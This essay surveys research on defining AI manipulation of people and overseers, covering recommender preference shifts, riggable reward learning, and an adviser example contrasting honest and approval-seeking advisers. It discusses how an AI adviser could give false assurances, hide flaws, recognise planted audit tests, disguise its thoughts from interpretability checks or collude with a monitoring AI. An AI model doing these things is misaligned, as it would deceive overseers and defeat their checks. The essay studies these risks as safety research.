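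What a person would "otherwise" have believed could mean what they believed before the system did anything, what they would believe now if the system had not intervened, or what they would believe after thinking the matter through under ideal conditions. Suppose an overseer is about to approve a plan when an engineer sends them a damning test result, and an adviser persuades them not to take it seriously. The overseer approves the plan, as they were going to at the start, so the adviser had no influence if the baseline is the overseer's initial state. But the overseer would have rejected the plan if the adviser had stayed silent, so the adviser did have influence under the second baseline.

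### Penalising a recommender for shifting preferences

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, use the first two baselines to judge recommenders before deployment. A platform can't observe its users' preferences, only what it offered them and what they chose. Carroll and colleagues therefore train a neural network on these records to predict each user's next choice. The network first estimates the user's current preferences, and a fixed rule then turns this estimate into a prediction, assuming that people are more likely to choose what they value more.

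The trained network can then simulate real users. It predicts what a user would choose from a new recommender's offers, adds the predicted choice to the user's history, updates its estimate of their preferences, and repeats.

For the second baseline, the researchers would like to know how someone's preferences would develop if that person could see and digest everything on the platform. Nobody has data on such people, so the researchers substitute a recommender that offers items at random. They call the changes under it *natural preference shifts*.

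To measure distance from a baseline, let $x_t$ be the item the user picks at step $t$, $u_t$ the user's preferences at that step, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ the baseline preferences. Items and preferences are vectors, and $x_t^\top u_t$ is the item's value to the user. The distance is

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[\,x_t^\top u_t - x_t^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\,\right].$$

It is large when users like what they are getting but would not have liked it with their baseline preferences.

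The test used simulated users who all started with similar tastes. The researchers made users with certain other tastes choose less randomly and so easier to engage, which meant a recommender could increase engagement by moving users towards those tastes. One recommender maximised only immediate engagement, and another used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over the whole interaction. Penalised versions were also rewarded for choosing items that suited each of the two sets of baseline preferences, with engagement and the two baseline terms weighted equally.

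| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Far-sighted, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted recommender was the most engaging, but its items would have been worth almost nothing to the same users if they had kept their initial preferences. Its distance from that baseline is $7.49 + 0.08 = 7.57$, about twice that of the short-sighted recommender. The penalty removed this distance and reduced engagement by about 30%.

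These recommenders were trained directly on the simulated users and scored using the users' true preferences. A real platform would have to rely on the network for both training and scoring. When the researchers did this, the network still ranked the penalised far-sighted recommender above the unpenalised one. But it estimated the total of the unpenalised recommender's three scores at 7.17, when the true total was 3.36. Its estimate for the penalised one was close (15.15, against 15.52), so the larger error was in favour of the recommender that the method was meant to catch.

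Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences change in more complicated ways, for instance when people learn something about the world. Their penalty is deliberately cautious, since it applies to any shift that nobody has listed as safe. Using the initial baseline alone would produce a system that tries to keep people's preferences static, which they don't want. The random recommender is a doubtful stand-in for having no system, because a feed of random items influences people too.

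### The honest adviser has more influence

In the approval example, we can count how often each adviser leads the overseer to a different decision from the baseline. Using the initial state or silence as the baseline gives the same count, because only the adviser can change this overseer's mind.

| Baseline | Decisions changed by the truth-rewarded adviser | Decisions changed by the approval-rewarded adviser |
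|---|---|---|
| The adviser is silent | 20% | 0% |
| The adviser reports at random | 40% | 33% |
| The overseer knows whether the plan is safe | 0% | 20% |

When the baseline is silence, as before, only the honest adviser changes any decisions. The closest equivalent to the random recommender is a random adviser, which says "safe", says "unsafe" or stays silent equally often. Using it as the baseline also makes the honest adviser look worse.

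Measuring beliefs instead of decisions does not help. Suppose the overseer fully trusts the adviser and, if the adviser stays silent, believes the plan is safe with probability 0.8. A report of "safe" raises this probability by 0.2, and a report of "unsafe" lowers it by 0.8. The honest adviser therefore moves the overseer's belief by $0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.32$ on average, while the approval-rewarded adviser moves it by only 0.2. More informative reports generally move beliefs further, so penalizing movement away from what the overseer would believe after silence partly penalizes informing people.

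The result also depends on what the overseer would do unaided. If only 40% of plans were safe, a trusting overseer who heard nothing from the adviser would reject every plan. The approval-rewarded adviser would then change every decision, and the honest one would change 40% of them. The dishonest adviser now has more influence, which is the desired ranking, but penalizing influence would still discourage the honest one from getting safe plans approved.

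Only the fully informed overseer gives the right result for both advisers. But working out what that overseer would decide requires already knowing which plans are unsafe, and anyone who knew that could tell the real overseer.

### Comparing a person's values with and without the AI

The AI safety researcher Max Harms used silence as the baseline in a formal measure of manipulation that he proposed in 2024. He wants AI systems whose only goal is to keep a human, the principal, able to guide and correct them. Such a system must not get its way by changing what the principal wants. Let $V$ be the principal's values, $\pi$ the AI's policy, and $\pi_0$ the *null policy* of doing nothing. The measure is

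$$\text{manipulation}(\pi) = \frac{1 + \max(0,\, -\text{empowerment}(\pi))}{\text{sim}\big(P(V \mid \pi),\, P(V \mid \pi_0)\big)} - 1.$$

The similarity in the denominator is 1 if the principal's values have the same probability distribution under both policies, and 0 if the two distributions do not overlap. Empowerment is how much the AI increases the principal's power to get what they value through their own actions. The numerator is above 1 only if the AI reduces that power.

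For example, suppose the principal would have had a 90% chance of valuing wilderness above economic growth if the AI had done nothing, but has only a 50% chance after a long conversation with it. Harms suggests $e^{-D}$ as one similarity function, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions. Here it gives 0.6. If the principal's power is unchanged, the manipulation score is $1/0.6 - 1 \approx 0.67$. The score is the same whether the AI fairly set out the arguments on both sides or wore the principal down.

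Harms concedes that the measure discourages an AI from helping people change in ways they would want on reflection, even by talking about the history of philosophy, and says he knows of no better formalism. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes responds that Harms understates the problem, because even true information can change what a person wants. After a reply from Harms, Byrnes added that this might be an overstatement.

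The milder view can be defended because a warning that a plan is unsafe changes what the overseer wants to do with the plan, but need not change how much they value safety, and the measure compares only values. In the approval example, both advisers then score zero. The honest adviser changes no values and takes away no power, while the approval-rewarded adviser leaves the overseer approving every plan, as they would have if the adviser had said nothing. The measure no longer penalises honest warnings, but it also doesn't detect the false reports.

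The null policy also causes problems when somebody else is trying to change the principal's values. If a propagandist would have brainwashed the principal had the AI done nothing, the brainwashed principal is the baseline, and protecting the principal counts as manipulation. The AI might even do the brainwashing itself to match the baseline. Similarly, people would probably switch off an AI that did nothing and build another. If the second AI would have changed the principal's values, the first has an incentive to change them in the same way.

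Harms suggests fixing this by shortening the comparison, so that the baseline is what the principal would value if the AI froze for, say, one minute. An AI could then build the principal a fortress against propaganda when asked to, because a minute's inaction would make little difference to the principal's values. But each comparison starts from where the previous one left the principal, so a slow change could become large over time even though each comparison shows only a small difference.

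Harms has since abandoned the whole formalism because a minus sign in its measure of power could reward an AI for making the world as bad as possible by the standards of most values.

### What the person would conclude on reflection

Byrnes considers a baseline that would allow good counsel, namely what an idealised copy of the person would conclude with unlimited time and good conditions for reflection. An AI would be manipulating the person if it pushed them away from those conclusions, and counselling them if it pushed them towards those conclusions.

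Byrnes thinks this is worth considering, but doubts that reflection has a single well-defined result. Someone with infinite time to think might go mad, so we would need a rule for when to stop. Even if there were a definite result, we might not like it, and it is unclear how many people would reach true beliefs. A commenter on the post goes further, describing people as bundles of contradictory desires that can't be coherently extrapolated.

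An ideal overseer judging whether a plan is safe needs information as well as time to reflect. The question has one right answer, but an overseer with no evidence about this particular plan could reflect forever and still be left with a probability of 0.8. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) discuss an old philosophical version of this idea, the *ideal observer*, who is fully informed, impartial and calm. One proponent required the observer to be omniscient. Carroll and colleagues conclude that nobody can put a real person in such a state to ask what they think.

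Somebody therefore has to estimate what the overseer would conclude after ideal reflection. The overseer can't do this reliably, or they wouldn't need an adviser. If the adviser does it, the adviser decides what counts as manipulating the overseer. An adviser that estimates wrongly, or gains from doing so, could then steer the overseer and sincerely call it advice. Byrnes also points out that such an AI might resist correction now, on the grounds that it knows what we would eventually want. He suggests that ideal reflection may be a different goal for AI rather than a definition of manipulation.

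### Learning processes that an agent cannot rig

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study a related problem with agents that learn their goals from people while already pursuing them. Such an agent might push people into giving it goals that are easy to achieve. The paper's test is whether what the agent learns depends on how it behaves, rather than how much it influenced anyone.

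They define two conditions. A learning process is *unriggable* if, at every stage, the reward function the agent can expect to end up with is the same whatever policy it follows from then on. It is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the environment fix the probability of each reward function, so that the agent can only find out more about those facts. Formally, there must be probabilities $P(R \mid \eta, \mu)$ of each reward function $R$ in each possible environment $\mu$ such that, after any complete history $h$ of actions and observations,

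$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h).$$

Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, but the reverse is not always true.

The main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and follows the answer. Reward is easier to get as a banker (10) than as a doctor (1). If the parents always agree, asking either one reveals an answer that was already settled, and the process is uninfluenceable. If the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask, so the process is riggable.

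In the intermediate case, each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But when the parents disagree, which parent the child asks still determines the career.

In a chess example, a coin flip determines which side an agent will play, and the agent earns reward if that side wins. Before the flip, the agent can reverse the reward so that it is rewarded for losing instead. Each colour is still equally likely to be the one whose victory is rewarded, so the process is unriggable. The agent reverses its reward anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

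Fixing an average is therefore not enough to protect an overseer, just as it did not protect the judge from the prosecutor's choice of test.

Armstrong and colleagues trained agents on a small grid, with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south and the parents to either side. Each move carried a penalty of 0.1. They compared the standard agent with one whose goal was whatever the mother would say if asked, and scored both by the mother's answer.

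| Parents' answers | What the standard agent does | Reward it expects | Reward by the mother's answer | Reward of the other agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody, takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All combinations equally likely | Asks the father, follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

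In the first case, the standard agent wastes moves asking a question whose answer it already knows. In the second, it avoids asking because the answer would be unwelcome. Until it asks, it gives each career a probability of one half, so taking the money seems worth nearly 5. An overseer might never notice this kind of manipulation, because the agent says nothing.

Suppose we tell an agent to maximise whatever reward someone will write in an envelope in an hour's time. The agent can write the message itself. If we instead tell it to maximise the reward someone *would* have written had we never turned it on, it gains nothing by writing the message itself. The same method makes any learning process impossible for the agent to influence.

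For the adviser, this again means using silence as the baseline. Suppose the adviser learns which plans are good from the overseer's approvals. This process is riggable, because the overseer approves 80% of plans after honest reports but all of them if the adviser always says "safe". We could prevent rigging by counting a plan as good if the overseer would have approved it with the adviser switched off. But without the adviser the overseer approves everything, so the adviser would learn that every plan is good. We could instead use what the overseer would have decided after honest reports, which gives the right answer in this example. However, the designer would then need to know what good advice looks like, as with the default action in a path-specific objective.

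Armstrong and colleagues accept that a process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running. An uninfluenceable process needs its terms defined rigorously in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". This is a serious drawback for an overseer, who may want to change the rules after learning something new.

### When the standard of judgement changes too

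A person's standards can change along with their beliefs. The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues models this with a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process has states of the world, actions, probabilities for how actions change the state, and one reward function. The dynamic version adds *cognitive states*, which can include a person's preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the AI's actions can move the person from one cognitive state to another.

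The model uses the second baseline to define influence. A policy influences the person if it makes some sequences of their cognitive states more or less likely than they would be under a policy of doing nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy for it influences the person.

In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob originally values being left alone at 10 per step and seeing conspiracy theories at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values being left alone at −100 and seeing more at 100. If the system then leaves him alone, he returns to his original state.

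Suppose we score each step by Bob's views at the time. Over two steps, showing him conspiracy theories earns $-100 + 100 = 0$, and leaving him alone earns 20. Over three steps, showing him the theories earns 100 and leaving him alone earns 30, so the best policy is to convert him. Bob is then pleased with the system, although he would originally have been appalled. They also prove, for a simple class of these models, that if a converted person yields more reward per step than an unconverted one, this scoring creates an incentive to influence people when the period is long enough.

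They compare eight objectives, each of which amounts to a notion of what it means for an AI to be aligned with a person who changes.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards converting Bob, given at least three steps |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Rewards converting Bob even in one step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in the views they started with |
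| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping them develop further, and can still reward unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the system may not change how they develop | May allow little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, ignoring later steps | Can still reward quick influence such as clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
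| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become, none of which may prefer having no system | May allow only inaction |

They find that each objective either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. Standard training on human ratings most resembles final reward, since people rate an answer after reading it. Much the same is true of the approval-rewarded adviser, because its reward depends on the overseer's judgement after hearing the report.

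Judging by someone's initial views can lock those views in and also lead a system to steer the person into a life they would hate, so it is less safe than it may seem. For example, a man named Derek might want above all to be a poet but hate the life once he had it. A system that goes by his initial views would encourage him to become a poet and then keep him at it, however unhappy he was.

ParetoUD, the most cautious objective, would prevent even the honest adviser from warning about an unsafe plan if we counted the overseer's beliefs as cognitive states. An overseer who believed the plan was safe would regard its rejection as a loss, so one version of the overseer would object to the warning. Carroll and colleagues say it may be better to model beliefs separately and judge outcomes by correct beliefs. This would allow the warning, but outcomes would again be judged by what a fully informed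 overseer would want.

Their most important argument for distinguishing conviction from steering uses another example with the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is lying tired on the couch, scrolling through bad news, and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising. After the nudge, she is full of energy and wants more of them. Many people would think the trainer was right to nudge Diana but the system was wrong to convert Bob. The two models are mathematically identical, so no rule based only on the model can produce both judgments.

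One could reply that the models leave out what matters, such as whether the conspiracy theories are true. Carroll and colleagues concede that the result depends partly on an incomplete description, but doubt that anyone could include everything relevant in practice. Adding the plan's actual safety to the model does distinguish the two advisers. This approach helps less when an adviser changes how much risk the overseer will accept, because there may be no fact to add.

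The model also can't directly represent a preference about how one's preferences change. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding this, which would let a person object to one route to a new opinion and accept another. A commenter on Byrnes's post similarly proposes that people can sometimes work out in advance which kinds of influence they would accept, as they do when they start therapy. Asking beforehand matters because, as Byrnes notes, a brainwashed person is by definition happy about it afterwards. But another commenter replies that a fair number of people who agree to therapy or coaching later feel they were manipulated. An overseer who agrees in advance to hear an adviser's arguments is making the same kind of prediction, usually without knowing what the arguments will be.

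## Can these definitions tell a convinced overseer from a steered one?

Six cases are enough to compare the definitions. Three come from the original example, in which 80% of plans are safe and the overseer approves a plan unless the adviser warns against it.

- Honest warning: the truth-rewarded adviser reports that an unsafe plan is unsafe.
- False assurance: the approval-rewarded adviser reports that an unsafe plan is safe.
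- True assurance: the approval-rewarded adviser reports that a safe plan is safe.

The others need an overseer who rejects a plan unless the adviser's argument convinces them. In these, only 40% of plans are safe.

- Selected evidence: an approval-rewarded adviser describes an unsafe plan's real benefits and leaves out its flaw.
- Flawed argument: a truth-rewarded adviser knows that a plan is safe from a proof the overseer can't follow, so it gives a simpler argument that it knows is unsound.
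- Sincere mistake: a truth-rewarded adviser fully trusts a safety test that has gone wrong, and argues from it that an unsafe plan is safe.

In every case, the overseer assumes that the adviser mentions any danger it knows about and uses only arguments it thinks are sound. In the table, "honesty" means a policy of doing both, and influence counts as covert if the overseer's assumption is false. The deception column uses honesty as the reference policy.

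| Case | Incentive | Intention, compared with silence | Intention, compared with honesty | Deception | Covert | Decision differs from silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest warning | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| False assurance | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| True assurance | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Selected evidence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flawed argument | Yes | Yes | Yes | About the argument only | Yes | Yes |
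| Sincere mistake | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |

The honest warning and the sincere mistake get the same verdict in every column, although one overseer ends up right and the other wrong. In both cases, an adviser that earns reward for correct decisions gave its honest view. Philosophers disagree about whether good faith should matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Claudia Mills holds that a manipulator must know that the reasons they offer are bad, while Jason Hanna thinks the reasons need only be objectively bad. Without the knowledge requirement, any adviser that persuaded people with a bad argument it sincerely believed could count as manipulative.

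In the flawed argument case, the overseer's belief about the plan is true, so the adviser has not deceived them about its safety. But the overseer would have rejected the plan if they had seen that the argument was unsound, so by the behavioural test they believe the argument is sound. That belief is false, and the adviser does not share it. Whether the adviser deceives the overseer therefore depends on which proposition we ask about, and an auditor who asked only about safety would miss the deception.

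This case is also a problem for a definition in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, where rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's rational scrutiny. An argument with a flaw too subtle for the overseer to find will withstand their scrutiny. Massimo Renzo's account handles the case better because it counts getting someone to do what they have reason to do, but for the wrong reason, as manipulation. A good teacher usually says that a simplified version is not the whole story, which is a reply to the objection that teachers simplify all the time.

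Covertness is the only column that separates the two honest advisers from the rest. But every "yes" in that column would become a "no" if the overseer learned how the adviser chose its words. Overseers also can't apply this test to themselves, because they would have to know what they were unaware of.

### The argument, premise by premise

The table suggests a general argument:

1. A useful adviser has to change beliefs on which its reward depends.
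2. Definitions by incentive and intention test only whether an adviser does this, so they apply to honest advisers too.
3. A definition that separates honest advisers from dishonest ones needs the truth about the matter, a view of how the overseer reasoned, or a norm for good influence.
4. An overseer whose adviser reasons better than they do lacks the truth, and may not be able to see where their own reasoning went wrong.

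If all four premises hold, this overseer can't find out whether they were convinced or steered unless somebody supplies a norm.

The first premise is not true of every useful adviser. A chess program that learns by playing against itself gives excellent advice, and nobody's beliefs affect its reward. A developer could also train a safety adviser on old plans with known results and have a program score its reports, so that its reward wouldn't depend on an overseer. But people would then use the adviser on new plans, including some that nobody can judge, and would have to hope that it was equally reliable there. It might also be bad at explaining itself, if Byrnes is right that an AI can't explain something new without caring whether the listener understands. So although the premise fails where the answers are already available, it is most plausible where people most need advice.

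The second premise needs a qualification, because intention does separate the honest warning from the false assurance when the reference policy is honesty. An honest adviser trivially intends nothing relative to that reference, since it is the adviser's own policy. But choosing honesty as the reference already assumes a norm for how a good adviser behaves, and that norm separates the two cases. If the reference is silence, the verdicts are reversed.

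Another possible repair to definitions by incentive is to check whether the belief that earns the most reward changes when the truth changes. It does for the truth-rewarded adviser, whose graph has an arrow from the plan's safety to the reward, but not for the approval-rewarded adviser, whose graph lacks that arrow. The usual test misses this difference because it ignores the arrow.

This revised test distinguishes the two advisers without requiring anyone to judge a particular plan. The truth is still needed during training, because a developer can create that arrow only if something in the training process responds to whether plans are really safe. The adviser that gives a flawed argument also passes the test, since its reward depends on the right decision and not on the reasons for it.

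The third premise fits the definitions covered so far. Deception requires a false belief, so someone has to know the truth to identify it. Judging covertness requires knowing what the overseer understands. Using a baseline requires either the truth, if the baseline is a fully informed overseer, or a norm for deciding which comparison is fair.

A commenter on Byrnes's post proposes a test that seems to need none of these. An AI that wants a future full of pink ponies will persuade everybody to want ponies, whatever they liked before, so an observer can predict the outcome without knowing who the listener is. If the AI is giving counsel, the outcome depends on the listener. The test works well for questions of taste, but an honest safety adviser would look manipulative under it, because the adviser should bring every overseer to the same conclusion about the same plan. On questions of fact,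 the outcome should depend on the plan, and checking that it does requires someone to know which plans are safe.

### Checking what you could not have worked out

The fourth premise assumes that someone who cannot derive an answer also cannot check it. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) explains that deriving and checking are different. In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a powerful prover and accepts its claim only if the answers pass enough checks. The paper adapts this to a person questioning a language model, and allows for mistakes by both.

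In their example, an organiser wants to know whether a conference schedule has conflicts. There are $J$ requirements about speakers and rooms, and for each check the organiser picks one at random and compares it with fixed records. If the schedule has a conflict, it fails each check with probability at least $1/J$, however persuasive the model's argument is. Each passed check adds evidence that the schedule has no conflicts. The organiser accepts the schedule once the evidence reaches a threshold set beforehand, and rejects it if any check fails or time runs out.

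This method's efficiency depends on the problem. If there is one conflict among 20 requirements, 20 independent random checks will miss it 36% of the time ($0.95^{20}$), so going through the whole list is better. Random checks work much better for verifying the product of large tables of numbers (matrices). The person multiplies both sides of the claimed equation by the same random column of zeros and ones and compares the results. A wrong answer passes each check at most half the time, so it passes five such checks at most 1 time in 32.

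More checks also give a true claim more chances to fail. Suppose the model answers adequately and the person checks correctly in 95% of rounds, regardless of earlier rounds. A true claim then survives five rounds 77% of the time and ten rounds 60% of the time. Zhang and colleagues identify conditions under which a series of small checks keeps both kinds of error acceptably low, but one big check with the same effort does not.

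Where such checks exist, the overseer doesn't need a definition of manipulation, because the limit on accepting false claims holds for any strategy the model uses, including the strategy of an adviser rewarded for approval. The overseer may still have been steered, but probably to a true belief.

The method covers only statements with a definite truth value, which "This plan is safe" rarely has. Someone also has to show how often each check would pass a false statement, and Zhang and colleagues take these error rates as given. They also ran simulations, without human participants, in which one language model questioned another about difficult exam questions. The questioner rejected most of the deliberately wrong defences in two stress tests, but the answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models.

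Without reliable checks, questioning an adviser offers less protection. Zhang and colleagues describe earlier experiments on *consultancy*, in which one model argues for an answer to a weaker judge and must defend the wrong answer half the time. Judges were less accurate with consultancy than when two models argued for opposing answers. When the consultants were human, many of the judges' errors came from the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence, which resembles the selected evidence case.

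An overseer who can't evaluate an adviser's reasons might still be able to judge whether the adviser is reliable. People accept most of what they know on somebody else's word. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) points out that accepting testimony often doesn't involve conscious reasoning, yet testimony is unlikely to be manipulation. By this standard, an overseer could be convinced of something they don't understand, provided they had good reason to think the adviser reliable. *Legitimate Deliberation* starts from the problem of how people could come to trust an AI's claims for good reason and not because it is superhumanly persuasive. Somebody then has to establish that the adviser is reliable, and the overseer may not be the best person to do it.

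### What access an auditor would need

An auditor can assess the adviser without following its arguments. They may know how the developer rewards the adviser, and they can change its situation and see what it does. But they need more than transcripts. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) proves that a supervisor with limited resources who sees only a system's text can't tell an honest system from one that fabricates plausibly. The result applies to any model, regardless of its size, training or prompt. The paper proposes giving the supervisor other signals that the model, under standard training, can't independently control.

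| Definition | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Incentive | The rule that produces reward, and a graph of what the adviser can affect |
| Intention | A way to guarantee an outcome and get the adviser to act accordingly, plus a reference policy |
| Deception | Plans that the auditor knows to be safe or unsafe, and how the overseer would act with that knowledge |
| Covertness | How the adviser chooses its reports, and what the overseer thinks it does |
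| Change from baseline | Similar overseers who heard nothing, or heard a different adviser |

For the original example, the most useful audit would be to plant flaws in some plans and see whether the adviser reports them. The always-approving adviser would fail on the first one. An adviser that hid one flaw in ten would have about a 12% chance of getting through 20 planted flaws undetected ($0.9^{20}$). The auditor knows these plans are unsafe because they planted the flaws, so they don't have to judge any arguments. This is a good reply to the fourth premise, because the overseer can use the auditor's knowledge of the test plans to decide how far to trust the adviser's report about a new one.

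However, people can only plant flaws they understand. An adviser that reported every planted flaw might still hide one that no auditor would think of, and finding flaws like that is what makes a stronger adviser worth having. It might also recognise the planted flaws and be honest only about those, much as the chatbot in Williams and colleagues' experiment behaved well with everyone except the few users who would reward bad advice. Planted flaws also wouldn't expose the adviser that gives unsound arguments for safe plans. The auditor would have to check its arguments against those of experts, or see whether the adviser stopped using an argument after learning that it was unsound.

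Another approach is to change how the overseer reacts. Carroll and colleagues describe earlier work that defines agents roughly as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. They suggest that if a system adapts to keep its influence over a person, its behaviour looks planned. Suppose an overseer starts ignoring what reports say and approves a plan whenever its report is long. With retraining, the approval-rewarded adviser would learn to write long reports about every plan. The truth-rewarded adviser would also adapt, writing long reports about safe plans and short ones about unsafe plans. Both would pass the test for planning, and the auditor could tell them apart only by checking which plans got long reports.

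Auditors could also look inside the system. In their Alignment Forum post, Ward and colleagues consider a developer who bases feedback on an interpretation of the system's internal workings. This gives the system an incentive to disguise its thoughts, because they affect its reward through the interpretation. Using a second AI to help the overseer has a similar drawback, since the first system gains by deceiving the second, and the two might collude.

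An auditor could cut the path by never letting the findings affect training. But a developer who learned that an adviser was dishonest would want to correct it, and retraining it until it passed the audit would restore the path. Auditors could reserve some tests for deciding whether to deploy the adviser. This weakens the incentive, although a developer who keeps submitting new versions until one passes still selects for advisers that pass.

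Access depends partly on who allows it. Carroll and colleagues noted in 2023 that outside researchers could rarely study the recommenders of large platforms, and that a platform would probably suffer if it published proof of manipulation. When Twitter released part of its recommendation algorithm, it left out the model weights, which an auditor would need most.

### Whether an exact definition exists

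Auditors could do all this and still disagree about what to call the result. Shlomo Cohen argues in a 2025 book, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions captures manipulation. He thinks we call influence manipulative when "operating a person like a mechanism" seems an apt description of it. This depends on several features, such as exploiting a weakness or not being transparent, that can be present to different degrees, so in his view manipulation has no sharp boundary.

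Robert Noggle, also writing in 2025, thinks a single definition is possible. He defines manipulation as influence that works by getting someone to make a mistake. Trickery gives people false beliefs or unsuitable emotions, while pressure gets them to act against their own better judgement. His definition would cover both the selected evidence and the flawed argument, but whoever applies it has to decide what counts as a mistake. Noggle also wrote the encyclopedia's entry, where he leaves open whether people will find his account of pressure convincing.

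The legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubts that a precise definition can capture the everyday concept of manipulation, but thinks an approximate one is enough for a legal right against it. This seems reasonable for a law that courts interpret case by case. A developer who wants to include non-manipulation in an AI's goals may need more precision, because a capable system pursuing some other goal will tend to find the kinds of influence that the definition doesn't cover.

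Byrnes is looking for a definition that could withstand this pressure. He calls such a definition a "True Name", a term from the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, and he guesses that manipulation has none. He argues that our ordinary concept depends on an intuition that people's desires have no causes outside themselves. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we trace the action back to Bob's will and treat Ahmed as his instrument. If Ahmed presses a button because he wants to, we attribute the action to Ahmed's own will and don't ask what caused him to want it.

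But everything a person wants has earlier causes, including their biology, upbringing and conversations. According to Byrnes, the better an AI understood these causes, the less sense it could make of the idea that some decisions really come from the person and others from outside. He expects a very capable AI to plan with its accurate model of people instead of the cruder one in which "manipulation" means something.

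He considers the reply that a mistaken intuition may do no harm. The moon seems to follow him when he walks at night, yet he could work at NASA and calculate its orbit correctly, because he would ignore the intuition and use physics. An AI that treated its intuitions about free will the same way would ignore them when planning how to influence people. Humans who become good at changing what others want don't offer much reassurance either, since they tend to describe what they do as inspiration or leadership.

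One commenter objects that deception can be described without free will: one party says something false or incomplete, and the other predictably forms a wrong belief and acts on it in a way that serves the first. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli formalize a very similar idea, so the core of at least one kind of manipulation can be defined precisely. Byrnes replies that he discussed free will only to raise the possibility that no True Name exists, and that his main argument is that the alternatives he reviews fail. His argument is strongest for changes in what people want, where there may be no fact for them to be wrong about. It is weaker for an overseer judging whether a plan is safe, because the overseer can be wrong about that.

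Wentworth replied to Byrnes that a precise concept of non-manipulation probably does exist. He suggests that general intelligence works by breaking problems into smaller ones and handing each to another part of the same system. A part could often achieve its own subgoal more easily by taking over the other parts and making them work on it too, but a system whose parts did this would be hopeless at complicated problems. Any general intelligence built this way must therefore have some means of stopping its parts from manipulating one another. Wentworth speculates that there may be one natural solution, which humans may already use without being able to describe it, but he admits that his argument gives little idea of what it is.

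Byrnes answers that the brain doesn't have separate parts of this kind. He compares planning to looking at a large painting, where you focus on one area at a time but interpret it in the context of the whole. Someone who needs to dry a wool sweater quickly before an evening out doesn't ruin it on the hottest setting, because they still want to look nice. An equivalent AI would keep its supervisor's wishes in mind and drop any idea that would offend the supervisor. Byrnes considers this the obvious default plan but doubts it will be enough.

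One commenter points out that people often get caught up in a subgoal and forget what it was for. Byrnes accepts this, but says they later notice the failure and learn from it. Another commenter thinks Wentworth's point holds even if the brain works on one thing at a time. A person who has to buy food might set a reminder, but would not consider making themselves vomit to get hungrier and buy more. Something keeps their present planning in line with their other aims, and that still needs explaining.

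Even if Wentworth is right, the solution may not be a definition. One commenter suggests giving a part of the mind a limited problem. A part that plans a trip to the shop can choose between turning left and turning right, but can't choose to brainwash the rest of the mind. Restricting the part's options prevents manipulation without having to distinguish good influence from bad. An adviser that has to explain new ideas in ordinary language can't be restricted so easily. The adviser is also stronger than the overseer, while the parts of one mind can be roughly equal in ability.

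Another comment comes closer to a criterion. Minds that discovered they were vulnerable to strange persuasive messages would learn to block them, but would not want to block evidence, explanations or open disagreement. Attempts to change one another's minds might then come to look like ordinary argument. Legitimate influence would be whatever a reasoner chooses to remain open to after learning how it works. This fits the idea of conviction well, but it assumes that listeners can spot lies and repair their own weaknesses, and an outmatched overseer may be unable to do either.

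Another proposal in the comments comes from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation. Roughly, the AI should take an action only if the person's possible future selves, across all the actions it might have taken, would on the whole approve. Suppose the AI could show someone an advertisement so persuasive that they would want the world full of paperclips. The future selves who never saw it could ask what it would have done to them, and most would be horrified, so the AI doesn't show it. This avoids relying on the judgement of the future self who was persuaded. But the future selves need truthful answers to their questions, so the proposal requires an honest AI from the start.

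Some commenters think a precise definition is unnecessary. A person could tell an obedient AI not to manipulate them by their own standards and to report anything borderline. If it reported that it kept emphasising how wonderful pink ponies were, the person could tell it to stop. Another commenter doubts this would work if the AI had ponies as a goal alongside obedience. It would look for ways to influence the person that they wouldn't object to at the time, or make sure they never asked the right question.

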